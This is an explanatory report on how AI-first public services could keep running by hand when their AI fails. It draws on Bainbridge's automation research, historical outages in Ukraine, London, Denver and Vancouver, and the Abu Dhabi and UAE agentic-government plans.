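# Manual fallbacks in public services designed around AI from the start

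## What is an AI-first public service, and what makes up a manual fallback?

An AI-first public service is one whose designers planned its staffing, tools and procedures from the start on the assumption that artificial intelligence (AI) would do the routine work. For example, a ministry might set up a benefits scheme in which software decides ordinary claims and a small staff handles the unusual ones. Most automated public services are instead retrofits, which people ran by hand before AI or other automation was added. The difference matters most when the AI fails, a supplier or government cuts it off, or the operator has to switch it off. What the service can still do then depends largely on its manual fallback, which consists of the people, knowledge, tools, authority and time needed to run it without its AI.

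Officials and vendors more often write "AI-native" than "AI-first". Hamed (2025), who runs cloud operations and infrastructure for the government of Abu Dhabi, uses the word in *A blueprint for the future* for a government built around AI from the start, rather than one that adds algorithms to an old bureaucracy. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on AI agents (software that carries out tasks in several steps with little human direction), draws a similar contrast. It describes earlier digitisation as replacing paper forms and counters with online forms and apps while leaving the organisation of government as it was.

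Software engineers also use "AI-native" to mean software that keeps learning and changing. *A Grey Literature Review of AI-Native Applications* (2025) contrasts this with traditional software, which delivers a predefined and fairly stable set of functions. Continual change is a problem for a manual fallback because a clerk who could work through a fixed rule on paper cannot do the same with a procedure that exists only as the current state of a model.

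### One benefits office in two forms

A hypothetical office decides 1,000 claims for housing support each working day. In the retrofit version, where AI was added to an existing service, a hundred caseworkers used to decide ten claims each per day. They read the form, checked the claimant's income, looked up the rate in a table and signed the award. The authority later bought software that reads the forms and proposes a decision. Some caseworkers have since left, but others remain, the rate table still exists, and the regulations still let a caseworker of a certain grade sign an award.

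In the AI-first version, the authority never had the hundred caseworkers. It hired twelve people to handle appeals, odd cases and claimants who come in person. Hamed outlines a similar service in which AI checks forms and scores eligibility, staff handle the exceptions, and a "benefits engine" adjusts subsidies every month using data on income, inflation and housing. With such an engine, staff may have no rate table to look up. Ilves and colleagues also expect back-office agents to decide cases and escalate only the unusual ones.

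Now the AI stops in both offices. Twelve people working only on claims, at a caseworker's full speed, would decide 120 a day and leave 880 undecided. After ten working days, 8,800 households would be waiting. This estimate is optimistic because none of the twelve has ever had the job of deciding ordinary claims.

Some public servants reject the AI-first version. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, said that for now AI should not make decisions that affect benefits payments or claims.

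### The five parts of a manual fallback

- People: enough staff, on site or within reach, to do the work that the AI did.
- Knowledge: their ability to decide an ordinary case, and their grasp of where the current cases stand.
- Tools: forms, records, rate tables and a means of payment that all work without the AI.
- Authority: somebody's power to switch the AI off, and the staff's power to take the decisions themselves.
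- Time: an interval between the failure and the first serious harm that is longer than the staff need to get going.

A manual fallback needs staff, skill, case files, authority to issue awards, and time, and it fails if any one of these is missing. Suppose a neighbouring authority lends the AI-first office ninety experienced caseworkers on the morning of the failure. If the case files exist only inside the AI system, the caseworkers have nothing to base decisions on. If they can open the files, but the rules have the system issue awards and name no officer who may sign one, they can prepare decisions but pay nobody. If rent is due on Friday and the office needs until Monday to find out who can sign, the tenants miss their rent. If the office has everything except experienced staff, it pays quickly but often wrongly.

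Knowledge is the easiest part of a manual fallback to overlook, because its loss doesn't show on an organisation chart. *Fault Lines* records a near miss in which a social worker used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, but she read it and caught the error. Someone who had never carried out an assessment would have been less likely to catch it.

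In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In 632 of them, a stop was possible but did not happen, and in 506 of those, the missing element was the legal authority to stop the system. Perez acknowledges that this share depends heavily on how deepfakes and similar content are classified. For physical harms and AI agents, the missing element was usually technical. Because the incidents come from all areas of life, the figures are a reason to check who may switch off a public service's AI, but they don't show how often that authority is missing in public services.

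A written plan does not by itself supply any of the five parts. Shelby (2026), writing about British financial firms in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a documented fallback without resources is no control at all. The human path counts only if it has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise doing so often enough. In one of his examples, a firm's AI assistant answers customers and a staffed contact centre serves as the fallback. The risk is that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre below the size the fallback requires. Small cuts like this can turn a retrofit into something very like an AI-first service without anyone deciding that it should become one.

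How large the fallback must be depends on what it has to deliver. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain a defined minimum during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments, rather than a duty to restore normal service. The difference matters a great deal in the imagined office, where twelve competent people can decide all the urgent claims on the day they arrive if one claim in ten is urgent.

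### What can follow a failure

When an AI system fails, people can run the service by hand, simpler automation or a second AI system can take over, or the service can stop in a safe state.

Manual operation needs all five parts, and in some services there is never enough time. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, which people are physically too slow to do.

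Simpler automation usually means a program with fixed rules. In the benefits office, it might apply a flat rate by household size and leave the fine adjustments for later. *Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems* (2025) recommends something similar for software built on generative AI, which should try more conservative approaches before it gives up on a failing component. But somebody has to maintain the simple program. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rules engine for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the engine, leaving no way to monitor payments without AI. An AI-first service never had such an engine, so its designers would have to write one as a fallback and maintain it even though it may never be used.

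A second AI system can do the whole job at full speed, provided that it does not fail with the first. A model can become unavailable quickly, as happened after a US government order in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company, a leading AI developer, received an order at 5:21 in the afternoon to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models. It announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Full access returned on 1 July.

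Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a service that could switch between models could have carried on. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few services can have come to depend on it, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly a model can be cut off than of the effects. If the order had covered all the company's models, a backup from the same company would have gone too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables both a system and its backup.

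The remaining response is to stop. A safe state is a condition, such as a parked vehicle or a closed valve, in which a failed system can remain without causing harm. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to halt in a safe state but, as Perez points out, doesn't define the term. An empty driverless bus at the kerb could count as one, but a benefits office that has stopped paying does not, because the harm grows every day. Its closest equivalent may be to keep paying each household last month's amount and correct the errors afterwards.

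Shelby sorts AI components by whether a firm could really replace them or do without them. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could replace it, "degradable" if the service could revert to a manual process or a rules engine, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. If the manual process has deteriorated too far to use, he counts the component as irreducible, however the firm has classified it in its own register.

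### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people struggle to take over from automation. It covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This removes the easy parts of the job and leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of hard ones, often without much support for doing them.

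The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that operators don't get to practise while the automation runs. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Timing and fine control fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it isn't used often. People develop it only through use and feedback, which is why Bainbridge had little confidence in classroom teaching on its own. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation.

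People who take over manually also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has minimal information to act on. Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Bainbridge argued that monitoring, which sounds like the easier duty, is impossible for a person. Even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs an alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. The plant also installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

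Her last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that unfold within seconds, she accepted only a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

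Bainbridge did not discuss offices, so applying her argument to benefits claims is an inference. Her point about touch and timing does not apply, but the rest applies fairly well. The twelve staff see the strangest claims and few of the ordinary ones, and the system issues decisions faster than they can read them. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This favours the office, since a caseworker usually has days to decide and a pilot may have only seconds.

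### How far the older evidence carries

Few AI-first public services have operated for long. In 2025 Ilves and colleagues wrote that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment, and Hamed expected most routine public services to run autonomously only beyond 2035. Ambitions have grown since. In November 2026 Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap* that the United Arab Emirates aims to transform half of its government operations with AI within two years. But this target doesn't show how such services perform in practice, and most knowledge about fallbacks comes from aviation, rail, power, health care and emergency dispatch, where people generally did the work before it was automated.

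That evidence transfers because it is mainly about people, whose skills fade without use and whose attention lapses whatever the machine is. In a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch argued that Bainbridge's points apply to every automated system that people help to run, and that they remained unresolved after more than three decades. Strauch, a retired US transport accident investigator, wrote the article as a tribute and is sympathetic to Bainbridge's argument. But he also cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one.

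*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents, citing early evidence that experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. It is a position paper, and this evidence concerns programming, which is quite different from public administration.

The older evidence also has limits. An operator could judge a temperature control system against its target. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents produce long, open-ended work, often with no single correct answer, faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. Failures can also be harder to see. A model whose accuracy drifts still answers on time and in the right format, so monitoring built to detect outages shows no problem. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Bainbridge described a milder form, in which automatic control compensated for a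 fault and hid it until it was too late, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A benefits office could underpay people for months without anyone switching to the manual fallback.

The organisations differ too. Airlines and railway companies do not build their own aircraft or locomotives, but Perez notes that they kept engineering and maintenance departments that could press the manufacturer. The bodies that deploy AI cannot inspect the model and rely on what the provider tells them about it.

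Former manual operators monitored the automated systems of Bainbridge's day, and she reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. An AI-first service starts without staff who have done the job by hand. Findings from retrofits therefore probably overstate how well its manual fallback would work. Where people who once did the job struggle to take it back, people who never did it are unlikely to manage better. However, its designers can budget for training, readable records and spare staff before the first claim arrives.

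## What does an AI-first service lack that an older service inherits?

A retrofit usually begins with most of a manual fallback, because people were running the service by hand until the automation arrived. Nobody plans this inheritance. It typically includes:

- staff who did the work by hand and know what an ordinary case looks like
- paper forms, card indexes and other records that need no computer
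- equipment that a person can work on the spot, such as a valve with a wheel
- spare premises, such as an old control room or a disused public counter
- legal procedures written for human officials, which name who may sign a decision.

An AI-first service has none of these unless somebody specifies them and pays for them. Older automated systems show how much this matters. Ukraine's electricity companies and the London Ambulance Service added automation to existing services. Denver's airport baggage system and the driverless metros of London and Vancouver come closer to AI-first services because their designers assumed automation from the start, but they ran on conventional control software, so applying their lessons to AI is an inference.

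### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers took remote control of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect a line to its supply, at more than 50 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The attack began at about 3.30 p.m., when operators at one company saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves and opening breakers.

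The attackers had also prepared to obstruct the response. They overwrote the software in the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers again from their desks. They wiped computers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and jammed one company's call centre for three hours.

The companies sent people to the substations instead. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations at about 3.35 p.m., according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security information centre, and SANS, a security training institute. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, written within weeks of the attack, describes how field staff switched substations from automatic to manual and closed the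 breakers by hand. All 80,000 affected Kyivoblenergo customers had power again by 6.56 p.m. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore power.

Inherited equipment and skills made this possible. E&E News, an energy news service, reported in 2016 that the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway credit the speed largely to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand and already dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment. Both men helped investigate the attack, and Lee now heads a company that sells security for industrial control systems. If they are right, the operators still had the skill partly because ordinary faults kept it in use.

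The companies also had to rely on the fallback for months. More than two months after the attack, they still could not operate the breakers remotely, and Lee and Conway put the loss of automation at almost a year.

Power distribution is a favourable case for manual work, however. SANS points out that a network keeps delivering electricity without its control system unless something opens a breaker. The crews had to reset the switches and then monitor them, whereas the imagined benefits office faces 1,000 new decisions every working day. E-ISAC and SANS also rate the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, and crews might not have coped so well if the attack had hit a thousand substations.

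### The London Ambulance Service, 1992 and 2017

The London Ambulance Service nearly discarded the manual methods it had inherited. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the control room used its new dispatch system semi-manually in the months before October 1992. Staff took emergency calls on the computer, printed each one on paper, and overrode the computer's choice of ambulance when it looked wrong.

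At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers switched to the full, paperless design. They removed the paper backup, rearranged the room so that staff sat in unfamiliar places, and told allocators to use only the ambulances the computer proposed.

The system needed near-perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free, but it didn't have this, and staff in the new layout found it harder to spot and correct the errors. The computer lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent several ambulances to the same incident, or sent a distant ambulance when a closer one was free, and it generated error messages faster than people could clear them. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, which lengthened the queue. The average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. After adjusting for the repeat calls, the inquiry team estimated that there were only 6% more calls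 than the October average.

On the afternoon of 27 October the control room went back to the half-manual method, with printed calls and extra call takers, and ambulance stations again helped to choose the vehicle. This worked reasonably well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November the computers slowed down and then locked up, and restarting them did not help. Staff checked the voice tapes to make sure they had lost no calls, then switched entirely to paper and sent out ambulances by voice and telephone. Few people were calling at that hour, so the disruption was small. The inquiry team noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, though some newspapers blamed the October breakdown for deaths.

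A few lines of code that a programmer had left in the system by mistake caused the November crash. They used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks none remained. A standby server should then have taken over, but it failed. The supplier had set it up only for the paperless system, and nobody had tested what would happen to the version with printers if the main server failed. The service could still fall back on paper procedures left over from earlier practice, and these worked. Staff still handled paper every day, so they had little to relearn.

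A quarter of a century later, London Ambulance Service still fell back on paper when its software failed, but by then it had to maintain the paper method deliberately. Its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) covers a failure half an hour into the busiest night of the year. Call handlers had regular training on the paper system, and a card index let them rank patients by the same method as the software.

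Working on paper was much slower, though, and staff could not keep up. The service normally takes 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 a.m., but on New Year's Day it regularly takes more than 2,500. Neighbouring ambulance services were too busy to help much, so the service diverted calls automatically and other agencies answered 494 of them. The computer was available again within 90 minutes, but staff then had to enter the paper records while calls kept coming, and normal working did not resume for another four hours. One patient died after a delay to which the manual dispatch system may have contributed. The service left it to the coroner to decide whether the delay affected the outcome.

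In April 2017 staff switched to paper for overnight maintenance. The upgrade failed, and they stayed on paper until 1.30 in the afternoon with no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. The fallback that worked on this ordinary morning had been too slow on New Year's Eve. Although staff already had regular training, the reviewers of the January failure asked for more refresher sessions for ambulance crews and the control room, and for laminated cards to remind staff which boxes on the form they must fill in.

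### Denver's baggage system

Denver first planned to move luggage at its new airport with tugs (small tractors) and carts, as other airports did, but gave up this manual method before the airport had ever used it. *Denver International Airport* (1995), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that the city chose a sophisticated automated system instead, despite the risk that it would not be ready for an October 1993 opening. The farthest of the three concourses was about a mile from the terminal, and the $193 million contract required the contractor to deliver bags from check-in to the aircraft within 20 minutes.

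In tests the system misloaded and misrouted bags, and some fell out of the carts and jammed the track. Westword's *Crash and Carry*, a report in a Denver weekly before the opening, pointed out that there was no backup if the computerised network failed. The airport could not open without some way of moving luggage, so it stayed shut. In 1994 the city ordered a conventional system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) estimated what the delay would cost if the airport opened at the end of February 1995:

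| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Operating deficit from January 1994 | $230 million |
| Income that the new airport would have earned | $37 million |
| Conventional baggage system | $51 million |
| Changes to the automated system | $35 million |
| Fees for issuing more bonds | $8 million |
| Total | about $360 million |

The conventional system cost about a quarter as much as the original contract for the automated one. It also cost less than three months of the airport's deficit of $18 million to $19 million a month, so with hindsight it would have been worth building in advance as a backup.

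GAO told Congress in 1995 that changes to the airport's scope and design had contributed to the four postponements, along with the baggage problems. The late fallback also took time to install, because the contractor first had to make structural changes to fit it in.

The airport expected the conventional system to take at most five minutes longer than planned for the automated one. The airlines disagreed, and United thought bags could take up to 50 minutes to reach its most remote gates.

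When Denver's airport finally opened in February 1995, only parts of the automated baggage system worked, and the conventional system handled much of the baggage. United eventually decided to shut down the automated system. Computerwoche's *United axes troubled baggage system at Denver airport* quotes a spokesman who said conventional handling had cost $70 million by 1995, more than GAO had estimated.

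Denver's baggage system never worked properly, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a reliable system stops. The city was also luckier than a typical AI-first service would be. The new building had no fallback, but the old airport, Stapleton, was still open and handled the flights throughout the delay, and tugs and carts were standard equipment elsewhere. *The Baggage System at Denver*, an article on the system's design, recommends that airports considering such automation install backup systems from the start.

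### Driverless metros

London's Docklands Light Railway and Vancouver's SkyTrain have run automatically since they opened in the 1980s, so neither had drivers from an earlier period to call back. Every London train carries an employee who looks after passengers in normal service and can drive from a panel at the front if the automation fails. SkyTrain relies instead on attendants who move around the network.

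The Vancouver operator commissioned McNeil Management Services' *Independent Review* (2014) after two long shutdowns. The review found 40 to 45 attendants and supervisors on duty across 33 stations and up to 58 trains. Even if all of them had gone straight to the trains, some trains would have had no staff. Staffing every train, as London does, could have added almost $20 million a year to a $107 million operating budget.

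The first shutdown began at 4.38 p.m. on 17 July 2014, when a circuit board failed in one of the four computers that controlled the trains. The trains in its area stopped where they were, as their designers intended. The board was more than 20 years old and the newer spares had different connectors, so technicians eventually took one from a training simulator. The computer was working by 7.50 p.m., but normal service did not return until 10.33 p.m. because the computer could not locate the trains. Staff had to drive each one by hand to a point on the track where the computer could detect it again.

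Meanwhile, passengers were sitting in stopped trains on an elevated track on a warm afternoon, some without air conditioning. After about half an hour, some forced the doors open and began to walk. Controllers then had to cut the power for safety, which stopped the ventilation on other trains and prevented attendants from moving them. The stopped trains were safe only as long as passengers were willing to wait in them.

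An attendant reached the first train after 24 minutes. But the operating rules allowed staff to drive only one train by hand at a time, so a train with a qualified attendant aboard might still have to wait. It took two hours to get everyone off.

The second shutdown, on 21 July, started when an electrician working on a power panel caused a short circuit with an uninsulated screwdriver. The control room lost its telephones, radio, public address system and most of its screens at once, because they all depended on the same supply. The trains were still running, but the staff could no longer see or call anyone and assumed the trains had stopped. Thirteen minutes later they reset the main switch to restore power, which cut off the train control computers and stopped every train. If the staff had known the trains were moving, they could have used the software to bring them all to a station first.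 Recovery took until 5.17 p.m., nearly five hours after the trains stopped, because staff had to drive almost 60 trains to their entry points.

SkyTrain's attendants could therefore drive trains, walk passengers along the track and help return trains to automatic control. They couldn't run a timetable by hand, and the railway wasn't designed for that. They had also had little occasion to practise a mass restart, because before the shutdowns staff had usually re-entered a train by hand only after special maintenance. Each re-entry could take ten minutes. In the four days between the shutdowns, staff cut this to five minutes, which suggests that nobody had examined the procedure closely before.

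McNeil Management Services treats driving as a task for qualified attendants, but its main concern about staff competence is with the people who maintain the control system. Many had worked on SkyTrain since its early days, and much of what they knew was unwritten. As they retired, new staff arrived without that knowledge, and the maintenance manuals were not detailed enough to supply it. The proposed remedy was to write the procedures down while the experienced people were still there. This might preserve the steps of a repair, but Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that a manual can replace practice.

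The review made 20 recommendations, at an estimated cost of $71 million. The most important for manual operation were:

- a change to the rules so that attendants can drive several trains at once
- enough staff to reach a stopped train in about 20 minutes, before passengers start to leave
- separate power supplies for critical systems, so that one fault cannot disable them all
- an automatic restart function that finds the trains again after a failure.

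TransLink (2014), the regional transport authority, accepted all 20 recommendations and had already begun some of the work. The change to the driving rule was in preparation when the review came out. The Canadian Press reported in *Vancouver's SkyTrain Requires Millions In Upgrades To Prevent System-Wide Shutdowns* (2014) that a $5 million upgrade to the control system topped the list. The larger projects were to take years to complete.

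The restart function was already available when SkyTrain upgraded its control software in 1994, but the upgrade did not include it. The Canada Line, a separate driverless line that opened in Vancouver in 2009, had it from the beginning.

### Are AI-first services worse placed?

An AI-first service opens without the means of manual fallback that an older service inherits, unless its designers have provided them. Tools and authority are the easiest to provide. In a benefits office, for example, the designers could require the system to save every open claim each night in a form that a person can read. They could also keep a simple rate table up to date and write rules that name the officers who may sign an award. The Canada Line's builders included a recovery tool from the start, a restart function that would have saved the older lines hours in July 2014.

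Experienced people are harder to specify. An authority can hire and train staff, but it can't give them years of practice on ordinary cases, and people who start their careers working with the AI may never learn the work at all. The crews in Ukraine and the dispatchers in London had learned their manual methods by doing the job, not as preparation for an emergency.

Designers also have to justify the cost of a fallback before anyone has needed it. An older service inherits its fallback at no initial cost, but a new service has to budget for one, and that funding can be cut. Denver dropped tugs and carts, and SkyTrain went without a restart function for 20 years. Even a funded fallback may not work, as happened with the untested server in London, so designers need to plan drills as well as equipment.

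A retrofitted service can lose its advantage, however. Nobody planned what it inherited, so nobody may be responsible for keeping it, and it can disappear through a series of reasonable decisions about retirements, storage space and old equipment. After the attack in Ukraine, American utilities began to ask whether they could also have fallen back on manual operation. E&E News reported that Tom Fanning, head of the utility Southern Company, named it as a fallback because the industry "used to do it". But the industry may since have lost both the manual controls and the people who used them. Michael Assante and two other security experts recalled a man they called Fred, who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when someone told him to. They proposed that utilities might need to hire people like him again for the most important parts of the grid.

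Others were less enthusiastic. Marty Edwards, who ran the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, said that manual control was easier to maintain in one small region than with staff scattered across several states. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called a return to manual methods at the expense of better cyberdefences "a step backward". Congress nevertheless used the defence authorisation law for 2020 to direct the Department of Energy to examine whether low-tech backups, including manual procedures, could replace some automated systems, as Senator King's office announced in *King legislation protecting energy grid from cyberattacks*. The United States was by then paying to study how to restore a manual capability that its utilities had once had at no extra cost.

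A retrofitted service that has lost the manual fallback it inherited may be worse off than an AI-first service. Its managers may still count on a paper procedure that no one remembers how to use, while managers of an AI-first service have reason to know that they inherited no fallback. SkyTrain's history suggests that this difference between the two kinds of service shrinks with age. The railway inherited no practical knowledge, but its first technicians built some up, and by 2014 the railway was losing it much as a retrofitted service would. These cases are too few to show how often either happens, but they suggest that, after the first years, maintaining a fallback matters more than whether the service inherited one.

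For now, an AI-first service can also borrow from older ones. The benefits office could sign an agreement with a neighbouring authority whose caseworkers still decide claims by hand, much as Denver could buy tugs and carts that other airports used every day. This will get harder as the neighbours automate too, and the agreement might stay in force long after the neighbouring authority has lost its last caseworker who can decide claims by hand.

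## What have AI-first governments and smart cities planned for failure?

Governments planning AI-first services have published much about what they will automate but very little about how staff would work if the AI stopped. Two of the most ambitious programmes belong to Abu Dhabi and to the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), of which Abu Dhabi is the largest member. Both governments have released mostly press announcements. Governments often keep continuity plans confidential because the details would help an attacker, so these two may have plans that outsiders can't check.

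Better evidence comes from South Korea, where a fire in September 2025 stopped 709 government computer systems. Those systems were ordinary software, so the fire is only a partial test of what an AI-first government would face.

### Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi wants to be the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027. Its strategy for 2025 to 2027 commits AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion), according to *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* (Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi). The government intends to digitise and automate all its processes, run all its operations on a "sovereign" cloud under the country's own legal control, and introduce more than 200 AI systems.

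The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) reported that more than 100 AI applications were in use across more than 40 government bodies by September 2025. In February 2026 it again gave the number as more than 100 (Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi, 2026). In July 2026 it announced that 35,000 civil servants would have Microsoft's Copilot assistant and set a target of more than 1,000 AI agents (Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi, 2026).

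These counts don't show how much the services depend on AI. Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi’s race to build an AI-native government* has a more useful figure from Wesam Lootah, a director general at the department, who says AI resolves more than 95% of service requests on its own. The requests come through TAMM, an app that offers over 1,150 public and private services. If people handle fewer than 5% of requests now, they would have at least twenty times as many if the AI stopped completely. The extra requests would probably be easier than their current ones, but staff would still need a way to decide which to leave.

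A system called AutoGov renews trade licences and disability cards without anyone filling in a form. When an ordinary service fails, staff can see what they have to do from the backlog of applications. If AutoGov stopped, there might be no such backlog, and staff would first have to find out whose licence or card was about to expire. A manual fallback for a service like this needs a regularly saved list of upcoming renewals, as well as people to process them.

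Most of Abu Dhabi's services are still retrofits. The department is trying to change this through "domain rewiring", which means asking how the government would build a whole area of work from scratch with AI. The first two areas are procurement and human resources. Software will handle all of supplier registration and place repeat orders, while a recruitment system will keep adjusting how it matches people to jobs as it receives data on hiring and retention. A recruiter could still match candidates by hand, but could not easily reproduce the criteria the system was using that week.

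The published material does provide for human help. Lootah promises a "human in the loop" at every stage, with telephone and video support, and home visits for people who need them. When a case needs escalation, a person steps in immediately. He also rules out automating everything, since some services intentionally keep a human touch. These arrangements should help a resident when the AI fails in their case but is otherwise working. They don't show who would take over if the AI stopped working for everyone, or whether the people answering the telephone could open a case without it.

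The department reported in 2025 that over 95% of its more than 30,000 employees had completed AI training. The training covers technical skills and responsible use, but the announcement includes nothing about practising the work without AI. Every government body has a chief data and AI officer responsible for adopting and governing AI. The department has not said in these announcements whether that officer can switch a system off, or how long any service can be unavailable before residents come to harm.

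Abu Dhabi has published more about protecting its computers. A central security centre supports about 60,000 users, and the department has a cybersecurity partnership with Microsoft that includes responding to critical incidents. Microsoft also supplies Copilot, some of the software behind TAMM and, with the Emirati company Core42, a sovereign cloud. A fault or dispute involving Microsoft could therefore cause a common-cause failure, affecting the public app, the staff's office tools and the security centre at the same time. This is an inference from the list of products, and the department may have separated them well enough to prevent it. The department requires all of Copilot's processing to stay inside the UAE, but that would not by itself remove the dependence on Microsoft.

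### The UAE federal government

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that AI agents would take on half of federal sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes a plan for agents that make and carry out decisions autonomously. Ministers and directors general will be assessed on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. The plan has no matching measure of whether a ministry could keep a service going without its agents. Officials judged on speed have a reason to postpone spending on a fallback, although the government also plans to introduce the agents in phases and assess the agents as it goes.

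At the same meeting the cabinet approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data. In everyday work this prevents conflicts between a paper file and a database. During an outage, however, staff might not know whether they could rely on printouts, or whether a decision written on paper was valid before somebody entered it in the system. The government could settle both questions in advance with an emergency rule.

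The cabinet then assigned responsibilities to each ministry in May and approved a list of services for the first phase. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* records that the cabinet also launched training for 80,000 employees, from ministers to new recruits. The training platform will run on AI agents. In November, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reported that nine technology companies had joined the programme.

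This training should help employees use agents and perhaps notice the agents' mistakes, but it doesn't give them practice in deciding ordinary cases. The government probably has plenty of people with that practice for now, but none of the published federal plans includes a measure to keep their skills in use. New recruits, whose first training will be in agents, may never acquire those skills.

The programme's stated principle is "Human leads, AI enables", which Huda Al Hashimi, a senior cabinet affairs official, repeated at a workshop covered in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). According to *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026), by the technology vendor Noqta, officials at the workshop outlined a framework for classifying which tasks agents may perform. If the framework reserves some ordinary cases for people, it could preserve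 their skill at handling them, but Noqta doesn't describe its contents. According to the same article, federal bodies have 90 days to choose a service, redesign it around agents and launch it, which leaves little time to write and rehearse a manual procedure.

The federal government also plans to monitor its agents. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, revealed an "agent control tower" for following their decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Faisal's *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (2026) reports that both AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously. Such a tower could catch the silent degradation that Shelby describes, but the published descriptions don't cover who would do a bad agent's work after reviewers stop it.

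The cabinet approved the full strategy on 25 November 2026. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists the strategy's targets, which include cutting the time that government operations take by at least half and keeping at least 90% of agent systems on secure government infrastructure. Ministries will build and run their agents on a shared platform called FedAI, reached through a single gateway. Sharing a platform saves money and makes security easier to enforce, but a failure of the gateway could cut off many ministries at once. The cabinet also approved a National Cyber Crisis Management Framework that day. The framework is a likely place for rules on continuity, but Gulf News gives only its name.

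Residents will use the programme mainly through Mira, an AI assistant that takes requests in the user's own language. It is due to start in March 2027 with services that include residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health care, and to cover all government services by the end of that year (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). The headline of Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026) describes Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. This may only mean that Mira will replace the government's other apps. If it also means closing counters and telephone lines, a resident whose passport is about to expire would have no way to renew it during an outage, and there would no longer be counter staff to take over.

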